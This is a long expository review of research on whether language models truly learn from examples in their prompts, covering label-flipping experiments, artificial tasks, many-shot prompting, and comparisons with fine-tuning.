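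Their result rules out a learner that ignores the order of the data, but not every Bayesian learner, because text often changes as it goes on and a prior learned from text may allow for that. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, the order of the examples can affect the prediction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) continues to develop a Bayesian account for large models and extends it to experiments that alter a model's activations directly.

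### Is inference a kind of learning?

A defender of the strict view could accept the Bayesian account and use it to argue that in-context learning isn't learning. If the model had every candidate rule before it read the prompt, the examples changed only how probable each one was. On this view, the model learned the rules in pretraining and performs inference when given a prompt. Xie and colleagues put "learns" in quotation marks when they introduce in-context learning, and describe the model as "selecting" a concept.

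The objection is appealing partly because "inference" has two meanings. Machine-learning engineers call any use of a trained model inference, whether or not the model learns. In statistics, inference means drawing conclusions about something unknown from data. Someone who starts out unsure of a coin's bias and narrows it down by watching flips has made an inference and learned something about the coin. Falck and colleagues accordingly speak of a "Bayesian learning system", though they deny that language models are one.

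Ridge regression makes it hard to separate learning from inference. Engineers use it as a learning algorithm that fits $w$ to data, and its result is exactly the mean of the Bayesian posterior under a normal prior. Wurgaft and colleagues even model pretraining as Bayesian updating between a memorising and a generalising strategy. If Bayesian updating could not be learning, their account would imply that pretraining isn't learning either.

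Another problem for the objection is that standard learning methods also choose among existing candidates. Ridge regression does so in the sense that its prior includes the slope 1.8, along with every other slope, before any data arrive. A learner in Valiant's PAC framework selects in this sense too. The cases differ in how much information the examples must supply. Picking one of 64 stored functions takes 6 bits, and picking one of 32,768 takes 15. Specifying eight numbers, each to one of a hundred levels, takes about 53.

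Experiments can test whether a model can go beyond its stored rules. The five-concept models of Xie and colleagues could not, but the transformers of Raventós and colleagues could fit new linear functions if they had trained on enough others. Whether updating probabilities over stored rules also counts as learning depends on how we define the word. The two-slope learner narrows down its candidates as examples arrive, and calling that learning doesn't change the prediction that it ends up 0.8 away from the true slope.

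The question is harder to test in a language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in its pretraining text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't even clear how to divide such text into tasks and count them. Without a list, researchers can't calculate what a model that only recognises stored tasks would answer, so they have to change the examples in the prompt and see whether the model's answers change with them.

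## Do the examples teach a language model anything new?

One such change is to remove the examples and write a better instruction. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) did this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, using two versions of GPT-3 to translate French into English. Their simplest prompt put "French:" before the source phrase and "English:" after it. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

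| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's wording, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's wording, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| "French:" and "English:", 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| "French:" and "English:", 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |

The larger model scored higher with the simple prompt and no examples than with OpenAI's wording and ten examples. Adding ten examples to the simple prompt raised its score by only 0.1 points, and adding a single example lowered both models' scores. GPT-3 sometimes treated the example as part of a continuing story.

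Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mainly help GPT-3 with "task location", finding a task among those it has already learned. Translation is a favourable case for this view, since Brown and colleagues had already said that a few sentence pairs can't teach a language. Reynolds and McDonell also couldn't rerun OpenAI's test with 64 examples. The larger model's published score on that test was 38.3, higher than the score of any prompt without examples.

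### Examples with random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the examples but randomised their labels. In a prompt about film reviews, for instance, each review would be labelled "positive" or "negative" at random. This is close to the control that De Houwer and colleagues' definition of learning requires. A conventional classifier trained on such data would do no better than guessing.

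"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all cases. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. When every label was wrong, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J still kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice tasks, though it lost nearly 10 points in classification.

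Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the kind of input text and the possible answers. Using more than eight examples made little further difference.

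These results show that the models hardly needed correct labels, but they don't show that the models couldn't learn from labels. A model that can already distinguish praise from criticism gains little from 16 labels that match its own predictions. To test whether a model can learn from labels, researchers have to use labels that it couldn't have predicted from its training.

### Flipped and arbitrary labels

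Wei and colleagues (2023) used two kinds of such labels in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. The table compares them with correct and random labels, using two invented film reviews.

| Labels | "A great film" | "A dull film" | What can help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | Earlier knowledge and the pairing |
| Random | either | either | Earlier knowledge |
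| Flipped | negative | positive | The pairing, against earlier knowledge |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | The pairing, which gives the labels their meaning |

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" tested five families of models on seven tasks, with 16 examples per class. One test flipped only the labels in the prompt and scored answers against the true labels. A model that scored 90.3% with correct labels would therefore score 9.7% if it followed the flipped ones perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the flipped labels on more than three quarters of the questions. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell no further than chance.

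Arbitrary labels also hurt small models much more than large ones. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did little better than guessing with 8 or 62 billion parameters but clearly better with 540 billion. Large enough models could also learn linear classification, where the label depends on a weighted sum of numbers.

Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, made models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. With arbitrary labels, it raised the accuracy of the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points. With flipped labels, the tuned models never fell below the level of guessing, as they would have if they had followed the examples. A chat model that ignores flipped labels may therefore still learn new ones. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2024), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is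 Not Conventional Learning*, also argue, against Min and colleagues, that models learn from labels, but not in the way conventional algorithms do.

### Measuring recognition and learning separately

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave task recognition a formal definition. A model that only recognises the task makes the same prediction whether or not it knows which label belongs to which input:

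$$
p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}\big) = p_\theta\big(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}_{i=1}^{K}, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^{K}\big)
$$

The left side has $K$ examples as pairs, and the right side has the same inputs and labels as two separate collections. Task learning uses the pairs. The researchers measured task recognition with random labels and task learning with arbitrary labels, such as numbers. Because models associated even "0" with negative reviews, the researchers reassigned the numbers to the classes for each prompt.

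They ran both tests on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. With random labels, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples. With arbitrary labels, small models gained almost nothing from more examples, while large ones improved steadily. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well as with ordinary labels. The largest LLaMA also improved but did not match its accuracy with ordinary labels.

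This helps explain why Min and colleagues found that labels had so little effect, since most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion parameters and 16 examples. It also adds to Wei and colleagues' finding that the largest GPT-3 could learn arbitrary labels but could not follow flipped ones. Learning what a new label means is apparently easier than overriding the meaning of a familiar one.

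But a model may have very little to learn in these tests. If it can already sort reviews by sentiment, it needs only one bit to learn whether "foo" means positive or negative. A task with six classes allows 720 assignments of labels, or about 9.5 bits. In comparison, the linear function of eight numbers in the previous section took about 53 bits to specify. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might connect the examples to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The linear classification test is less open to this objection, because knowing what the words mean doesn't reveal how to weight the numbers.

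Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that they compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models were at in-context learning. When the researchers combined the two abilities across models, two small models together outperformed one with more than twice as many parameters.

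The label experiments used models released between 2019 and 2023. In both studies that compared model sizes, larger models relied more on the labels, so the small effect of random labels found in 2022 is a poor guide to what current models can do.

### De Wynter's argument from the definition

De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, starts with the definition of learning and then tests four models on artificial tasks. He adapts the PAC definition by treating the frozen model, together with the examples and any instructions in its prompt, as the learner. PAC learning sets no condition on how the learner gets its answers, so it doesn't matter that the model uses the examples temporarily instead of storing them in its weights. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning fits the definition mathematically, and that experiments have to show how well actual models learn.

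De Wynter's version of the PAC definition is stricter than the usual one because it also requires a low error rate on data distributed differently from the examples. Wies and colleagues, like Valiant, draw the examples and the test questions from the same distribution. A model that does well only on questions like those in its prompt could therefore satisfy the usual definition but fail de Wynter's.

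### Nine artificial tasks

De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE, and his main results are based on 1.89 million predictions from each. He used programs to generate data with as little ordinary language as possible. One task used symbols such as "gfx" and "ltintprk". The prompts contained up to 100 examples, alone or with various kinds of instructions. Some prompts used chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the entries, so a model that had learned the rule should score about 95%.

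The table gives the highest average across models, the highest score of any one model, and the score of the best simple classifier (a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour method or a small neural network).

| Task | Average of models | Best model | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY: is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Pattern Matching: does the string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 96% | 87% |
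| Reversal: is one string the other backwards? | 61% | 77% | 72% |
| Stack: do these operations produce this string? | 73% | 92% | 72% |
| Vending machine: is the final balance right? | 81% | 94% | 84% |
| Maze: do these moves join two parts of a path? | 77% | 83% | Not tested |
| Maze: do these moves lead to the exit? | 63% | 70% | Not tested |
| Hamiltonian: does the path visit every point once? | 89% | 93% | Not tested |
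| Vending machine: calculate the final balance | 16% | 20% | Not tested |

Each average uses the prompt that worked best on that task. The averages for Reversal, Stack and Hamiltonian leave out at least one model that exceeded its text limit. All tasks but the last have yes-or-no answers, so guessing on them would score about 50%.

Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the gaps between models narrowed. Seven of the nine averages in the table came from prompts with 50 or 100 examples. But some of the early improvement had little to do with the rules. With two examples and no instructions, average accuracy on PARITY was only 16%, far below what guessing would achieve. The models often failed to answer in the required format, which de Wynter counted as an error. Much of the rise from 16% to 50% may have come from learning how to present an answer.

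The simple classifiers beat the average language model on three of the five tasks where de Wynter compared them. The best language model beat the classifier on every task except PARITY. The comparison favours the classifiers, which were trained on 2,000 examples, while the prompts held at most 100.

### Scrambled instructions and shifted data

De Wynter expected the instructions to matter less as examples accumulated. Let $Y$ be the event that the model gives the right answer, $p$ the instructions and $e_1, \dots, e_n$ the examples. If the parts of the prompt are independent given $Y$, then, apart from a factor for the question itself,

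$$
\Pr[\,Y \mid p, e_1, \dots, e_n\,] \;\propto\; \Pr[Y]\;\Pr[\,p \mid Y\,]\,\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr[\,e_i \mid Y\,]
$$

The instructions contribute one factor, while a hundred examples contribute a hundred factors. Treating these factors as independent is a strong assumption, but the prediction is easy to test by replacing the instructions with random words.

With few examples, the nonsense instructions gave low scores. With more examples, the best average reached 80% on PARITY, the same as with sensible instructions, and came within three points on Pattern Matching, one maze task and the vending-machine check. On the other five tasks it remained 8 to 21 points behind, although De Wynter says that scrambled prompts match or nearly match the originals. When he also scrambled the worked steps in chain-of-thought examples, average accuracy was only 23%, largely because many answers had the wrong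 format. GPT-4 Turbo still reached 76% on Stack.

If the instructions are nonsense and the inputs are strings of zeros and ones, a model has to work out the task from the examples. But it may still be recognising a task it already knows, because PARITY is a standard exercise in computer science. The model can't recall the answers if the strings are newly generated, but it could still recall the rule.

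One of de Wynter's results with GPT-4o is easier to explain by earlier knowledge or the instructions than by learning from the examples. When he gave it only examples with the answer "no", its average accuracy was at least as high as with the usual mixture. A classifier that had learned only from those examples would have had no reason to answer "yes". De Wynter calls this robustness to the proportion of labels, but most of his prompts also described the task, and GPT-4o could have used this to work out when to answer "yes".

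To test robustness in his stricter sense, de Wynter changed the probabilities in the programs that generated the test data, making the questions less and less like the examples. Accuracy fell slightly for most kinds of prompt and most for chain of thought, which had a fitted slope of $-1.4$, compared with $-0.4$ for examples without instructions. Chain of thought was also the best method on four tasks, so the prompts that helped most on familiar data were not the most reliable.

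The shift made some tasks harder as well as less familiar. For example, the average Reversal question grew from 86 to 567 characters, while PARITY questions stayed at about 17. The simple classifiers also did worse on shifted data in every task except PARITY, so this weakness isn't unique to learning from a prompt.

De Wynter's other reason for doubt is that accuracy varied so much between related tasks. A finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of internal states, can find "abcabb" in a string or check a route through a maze. A learner that could learn any finite automaton from examples should do well on both tasks, but the models averaged 94% on the first and 63% on the second. He concludes that the models use statistical features of the prompt without fully working out the relations that define a task. He calls in-context learning a form of learning,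 "albeit not a robust one".

Uneven results are strong evidence that in-context learning is not a general-purpose learning method, but weaker evidence that it is not learning, since conventional learning methods also work better on some tasks than others. De Wynter did not test reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He expects them to do better but still be brittle. The four models he tested date from 2023 and 2024, so his percentages don't describe current systems.

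### Languages the model has not seen

Recognition is easier to rule out if the task itself is new. For *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Wang and colleagues generated new tasks by inventing artificial languages.

A random automaton with up to 12 main states defined each language. In each state, the automaton could produce only a few symbols, and the symbol it produced determined the next state. A model read 10 to 20 strings from one language and had to predict each next symbol. The researchers trained small models from scratch on up to 40,000 such problems and tested them on automata absent from training. Transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks, although no design did well with a single layer.

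To predict a symbol, the larger transformers appeared to look up what had followed the same two symbols earlier in the text. Suppose "nh" has occurred four times in a prompt, followed by "a" three times and by "c" once. A simple counting model, called a 3-gram model, then gives "a" a probability of 75% and "c" 25%. The researchers compared predictions by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap:

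| Compared with a large transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Counts with learned weighting | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to infer the automaton | 0.31 |
| True probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were thus closer to those of the counting models than to the true probabilities. It got information about a new language from the prompt, but apparently as counts, without fully reconstructing the automaton. It had learned to count by training on other artificial languages, just as the models in the regression experiments had learned to fit linear functions during training. These were small models trained for this one purpose, so the result doesn't show what a model trained on ordinary text would do.

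Researchers have tested language models on Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, in which a model is given a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and has to translate new sentences. A model that had not seen Kalamang in training would have to get the vocabulary from its context. Its knowledge of English, and of what a plural or a possessive is, would still come from its weights.

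A correct translation does not show that the model learned grammar from the book's explanations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compares prompts that contain the book's translated example sentences with prompts that contain its explanations. In one case, the example sentences helped the model get the grammar right more than the explanations did. In another, the model given only the examples mostly got "coconut leaves" right but missed "one hundred", while the model given only the explanations translated "one hundred" correctly. Looking up a word in a list is closer to Dietterich's database than to his inductive leap, so a test of learning has to include sentences that can't be translated with the word list alone.

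### What contamination can explain

Contamination means that a model's training text included material from a test. It could explain a high score on a familiar dataset, especially if the model gets that score without examples. It could also explain why random labels do little harm, if the model has memorized the correct answers. Contamination becomes more likely with time. Kalamang example sentences are on public websites, so a newer model may have been trained on some of them before anyone gives it the grammar.

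Remembered answers can't explain why text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels, since recalling them would have kept its score high. A model also can't use them to work out whether "0" means positive or negative when the researchers decide this at random for each prompt. Familiarity with the task is a more serious difficulty, because it remains even if every question is new.

Pretraining also appears to supply the ability to use examples. De Wynter ran five of his tasks on a Qwen 2 model with random weights, and the model produced gibberish and scored zero no matter how many examples it was given. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) traces part of the ability to ordinary text in which phrases repeat a pattern. Removing such patterns from the training text of GPT-2 models reduced their in-context learning accuracy by a relative 51%, while removing the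 same amount of text at random reduced it by 2%.

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested the Pythia language models on tasks that require no knowledge from pretraining, only the ability to find and copy patterns in the prompt. The models did better than memorisation would explain. But the paper cautions against treating in-context learning as a symbolic algorithm that works regardless of how a task is structured or how common its tokens are.

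## What do hundreds or thousands of examples add?

The experiments with random and arbitrary labels used short prompts, and de Wynter stopped at a hundred examples. If examples only help a model recognise a task, a thousand more should add little after the first handful. Researchers can test this with many-shot prompts, which contain hundreds or thousands of examples.

*AdapShot* (2026) credits Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues with pioneering the systematic study of prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples in 2024. They used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, report that Gemini did better with these prompts than with short ones at both classifying text and writing longer answers. But *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) points out that the longest prompt was not always the best.

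Bertsch and colleagues' own experiments used smaller models, mainly versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Their tasks included Banking-77, in which the model sorts messages to a bank into 77 kinds, such as a failed top-up or a lost card, and Clinic-150, which has 151 labels for requests to a digital assistant. On five classification tasks, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of one Llama 2 version by 36.8 points on average, and by 50.8 points on one task. On some of the five, accuracy was still rising after 2,000 examples.

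Larger models gained less. The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early as the number of Clinic-150 examples rose from 50 to 3,000. They improved partly by giving fewer answers that weren't on the list of labels, so they were learning which labels exist as well as which one fits each request.

### Lookup or a better rule?

More examples could help the model build a more accurate rule by relating them to one another as it reads, or they could simply give it a better chance of finding one that resembles the question.

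To separate these explanations, Bertsch and colleagues divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. Normally, the keys and values of the thousandth example would depend on the 999 before it. The question at the end could still attend to every example.

On Banking-77, the model kept 95% of its full-attention accuracy when the examples were split into blocks of 50. With fewer than 10 examples per block, its accuracy was close to zero. Once the blocks were large enough, adding more of them raised accuracy sharply, although each example had no more context than before. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the model benefits mainly from having more examples to retrieve when it answers, and much less from encoding them together.

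The restriction still lets examples interact to some extent. With blocks of 50, an example can attend directly to as many as 199 others, and information can move two blocks further with each layer. More importantly, some ways of learning a rule don't need the examples to interact. For instance, a single gradient step from zero is a sum with one term per example, and the question's tokens can gather those terms by attending to the examples. The test is therefore evidence against a procedure that refines its fit to the whole set over many steps, but not against every kind of rule learning.

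A one-step rule would draw on all the examples, whereas lookup needs only the closest. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested this on Banking-77 and the same set of assistant requests. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B only the 10% of examples most similar to each question. Both models did almost as well as with the full set, especially in long prompts. Removing only that 10% lowered accuracy at every prompt length. These results are stronger evidence for lookup than the block test.

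Bertsch and colleagues also compared random examples with examples chosen because they shared words with the question. On Banking-77, this selection raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt had one example, but by only 4.9 points when it had 1,500. With a long prompt, the model can mostly find the relevant examples itself.

Grouping 1,169 examples from Clinic-150 by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, although the prompt contained the same examples. This means the model isn't searching a list of independent entries. It seems to encode an example usefully only when neighbouring examples have different labels.

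### Tasks where similar examples are not enough

Classification suits lookup, because similar messages usually have the same label. Zou and colleagues tested how far this holds for other tasks by removing either the 10% least similar or the 10% most similar examples and comparing the scores:

$$
\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l}\frac{P_{\text{least}}(l)}{P_{\text{most}}(l)}
$$

$P_{\text{least}}(l)$ is the model's score at prompt length $l$ without the least similar examples, and $P_{\text{most}}(l)$ is its score without the most similar ones. The seven prompt lengths range from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If $P_{\text{least}}(l)$ is 80 and $P_{\text{most}}(l)$ is 64 at every length, the "sample learning ratio" is 1.25.

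The ratio was clearly above 1 for classification. Removing the closest examples could also remove the right label from the prompt, which might have explained the result, so Zou and colleagues substituted dissimilar examples with the same labels. The pattern remained. The ratio was close to 1 for mathematics, summarisation and most reasoning tasks, which they called "all-sample" tasks. They called the classification-like ones "similar-sample" tasks. The table gives average scores for three of their 12 models.

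| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | Similar-sample | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | All-sample | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar-sample | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All-sample | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Nemo | Similar-sample | 33.4 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Mistral Nemo | All-sample | 38.3 | 33.1 | 30.5 | 27.1 |

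Across 12 models, the average score on similar-sample tasks rose from 34 at 1,000 tokens to 66 at 16,000, then to only 69 at 64,000. On all-sample tasks, even the largest gains were small, and Mistral Nemo's score had fallen 5 points by 16,000 tokens.

The name "all-sample" is too strong, because a model that ignored its examples completely would also have a ratio of 1. Zou and colleagues found that on some of these tasks, filling the prompt with new examples helped little more than repeating old ones. So the ratio shows where models don't rely on similar examples, but not that they combine all the examples in the prompt.

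A falling score does not always mean that the model failed to learn from the examples. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B began to repeat itself and gave the number of ways to choose 2 things from 9 as 42, though it had correctly given 36 with shorter prompts. The long prompt had impaired an ability that the model had without any examples.

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a related comparison in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, using up to 128 examples and including newer models. Averaged over five Llama and Qwen models, the examples most similar to the test question worked better than the least similar ones on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, the most similar examples did worse than both the least similar examples and an unselected set. Two geometry problems can use nearly the same words but need different methods, so a worked solution to one may mislead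 a model about the other.

More worked solutions did help some reasoning models. Qwen3 14B rose from 66.2% with 16 geometry examples to 73.1% with 128, and wrote 24% less reasoning before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stayed at about 76% on the same task, but rose from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories.

To test whether the models used the methods in the solutions, Chung and colleagues kept every geometry question and answer but replaced all the solutions with copies of a single one. With 16 examples, this made little difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3 14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3 8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. The researchers take this as direct evidence that models absorb procedures from examples. But the methods explain only part of the improvement, because with the wrong solutions the smaller model still kept 8.1 points of its 9.4-point gain and the larger one kept about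 half of its gain.

### Rules that contradict pretraining

A better test of rule learning uses a rule that conflicts with what the model already knows and whose results it can't look up. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of arithmetic. One of its nine rules adds a fixed number to every result, so 123 + 10 might equal 138. Another reverses the digits of every number before and after the calculation. The models had to infer the rule from solved examples and apply it to a new calculation.

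Without examples, GPT-5 scored 19.8%, because the altered answer matches the ordinary one in about a fifth of the questions. With 8 examples it scored 73.3%, and with 512 it scored 87.2%. With few examples, models often used ordinary arithmetic instead of the new rule. As the number of examples grew, failed attempts to apply the new rule replaced these errors. Examples in a prompt can therefore override a habit from pretraining, at least in part. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title about models that process images, which it tested with up to 32 examples.

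A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of examples, gives some indication of how a model improves. One imaginary learner has to choose among 150 equally common labels and answers correctly only if the right label has already appeared in the prompt, which has probability $1-(149/150)^n$ after $n$ random examples. Another starts with 100 possible rules, and each example has an even chance of eliminating each wrong one. The chance that only the right rule is left after $n$ examples is $(1-2^{-n})^{99}$. The table compares these learners with two real models doing the altered arithmetic.

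| Learner | 0 examples | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary lookup learner | 0% | 5% | 35% | 97% |
| Imaginary rule learner | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.3% | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.8% | 46.8% | 51.1% |

Lookup improves gradually over many examples, because each new one covers a few more cases. A rule learner improves abruptly once it has enough examples to identify the rule, and then has little left to gain. GPT-5's curve looks more like the second pattern, though it averages nine rules of different difficulty. Qwen2.5 72B gained little after the first 8 examples. It scored 81.7% when the researchers stated the rule and gave no examples, so it could apply most of the rules but often failed to find them. Its performance saturated even though the examples still contained useful information.

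The shape of the curve isn't conclusive by itself. With only two labels, a lookup learner would also improve quickly, since both labels would soon appear. To rule out lookup, a researcher still has to remove similar examples or use questions unlike any in the prompt.

On harder problems, adding examples often stops helping. In *MIR-Bench*, Yan, Ling and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models between 4 and 2,048 input-output pairs for functions from introductory programming exercises, then asked for the output for a new input. Most models stopped improving at or before 256 examples, though there was still room in the context. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy. Yan and colleagues suggest that in long prompts attention spreads to less informative examples.

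### How many examples would an ideal learner need?

A model can keep improving with more examples and still use them inefficiently. In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) compared how many examples a transformer and the best possible learner need to reach a given accuracy. They trained small transformers to predict functions made of sine and cosine waves, without revealing how many waves each function contained. The best possible learner follows Bayes' rule, averaging its predictions over all possible numbers of waves and weighting each number by how well it fits the examples.

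The transformer needed at most 10% more examples than the ideal learner to reach easy targets, which took up to about 19 examples on average. It needed about 45% more to reach the strictest targets. The transformer outperformed three standard statistical methods when there were few examples, but those methods did better than it as the number of examples grew.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the ideal learner's avoidable error after $n$ examples is $C/n$, and the transformer always adds a fixed amount $e$. To bring the error down to $q$, they need

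$$
n_{\text{ideal}} = \frac{C}{q}, \qquad n_{\text{transformer}} = \frac{C}{q-e}
$$

With $C = 1$ and $e = 0.01$, the ideal learner needs 10 examples to reach an error of 0.1, and the transformer needs about 11. To reach 0.02, the ideal learner needs 50 and the transformer needs 100. The ideal learner reaches 0.01 after 100 examples, but the transformer never does.

Joo and Klabjan call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the extra error never falls below some fixed level, however long the prompt. In their experiments, larger models and longer training prompts reduced the extra error but didn't remove the pattern. The experiments can't establish that the assumption also holds for large language models. The transformer was still learning, though inefficiently, since its error kept falling as it read more examples.

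### When earlier examples get in the way

The calculation assumes that every example belongs to the same task, but the task may change during a long session. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two numbers, with only one function in each training prompt. They then tested the models on prompts that began with up to 20 linear examples and switched to a quadratic function.

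Without the linear examples, the models made almost no error once they had been given more than two quadratic examples. Adding linear examples raised the error, and more of them generally raised it further. Additional quadratic examples reduced the error, each by less than the last. The error fell fastest in models trained on linear functions first and quadratic functions afterwards, and slowest in models trained on the two kinds alternating at random.

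Either looking up examples or fitting a rule could produce this interference. A lookup method would average answers from both functions, and a method that fits one rule per prompt would fit it to the examples from both. Training had not prepared these models for a switch between functions.

Language models are also subject to interference. Rød and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Coleman and colleagues with the chat model Vicuna-13B. The model answered every question about a short story correctly when the story was alone in the context, but its accuracy fell to about 75% when the context held eight stories. Summarising the earlier stories didn't prevent the decline, but deleting the oldest ones kept accuracy stable.

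The order of examples can affect a model's answers. Bertsch and colleagues found that shuffling 1,000 classification examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling 10. Chung and colleagues found the opposite for worked solutions, where accuracy depended more on order as the number of solutions in the prompt increased. When they arranged 64 geometry solutions so that each led gradually to the next, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 80.8%. With 128 solutions, the same method made almost no difference.

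Sometimes the length of the prompt is enough to lower accuracy. *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy on algebraic tasks levelled off at around 10 examples and usually declined beyond 50. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) lengthened prompts step by step and found that accuracy rose at first but eventually fell below its level with no examples.

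## How does learning in context differ from learning in the weights?

When a longer prompt stops helping, an engineer can fine-tune the model on the same examples instead. People rarely use the same material for both prompting and fine-tuning, so everyday use doesn't show how the results differ. A few experiments have done both and then tested the two versions on the same questions.

### Rules and similar cases

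Suppose a learner reads that a red square and a red circle are each a "dax" and that a blue circle is a "wug", and then has to name a blue square. Colour alone accounts for all three names, so a learner that looks for the simplest rule answers "wug". A learner that compares whole objects has no reason to prefer either name, because the blue square shares its shape with a dax and its colour with the wug.

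Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers problems of this form. Models that had the three combinations in their training data followed the rule completely. Models that had them only in the prompt chose the two labels about equally often, as a learner that relies on similarity would. The latter had first been trained on prompts with randomly assigned labels, which favoured neither the rule nor similarity.

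A language model with 70 billion parameters fell between these extremes. Given shape and colour words paired with nonsense labels, it followed the predictive feature more often than it did in a control prompt where neither feature predicted the label better. A model with one billion parameters showed almost no such effect. Small transformers also learned to follow rules from a prompt once the researchers trained them on prompts that required it. The preference for similar examples therefore depends on a model's training as well as on whether the information is in the prompt or the weights. Chan and colleagues did not test how language models use information in their weights, so the evidence for the full contrast comes only from the small transformers.

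### The same facts in a prompt and in training

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of learning in a released model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. It uses invented facts, which the model could not have known from pretraining. In one dataset, the model learns that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and then has to name the film's director.

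| Test | Training material | After fine-tuning | With the material in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a celebrity from the description | 3,600 examples | Close to 0% | Nearly perfect |
| Reverse a comparison of nonsense things | 100 comparisons, 10 copies of each | Lower than in context | Somewhat better |
| Draw the conclusion of a syllogism | 69 examples | Above chance | Much better |
| Reverse a fact in an invented hierarchy | 2,200 documents | Above chance | Much better |
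| Infer facts about a category from its parent category | The same documents | Poor | Barely better |

The near-zero score is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. In training, some celebrities' names had appeared only before their descriptions, while others had also appeared after them. The fine-tuned model always chose a name from the second group. Fine-tuning had taught it which names tend to come at the end of a sentence, and it relied on that pattern instead of the fact.

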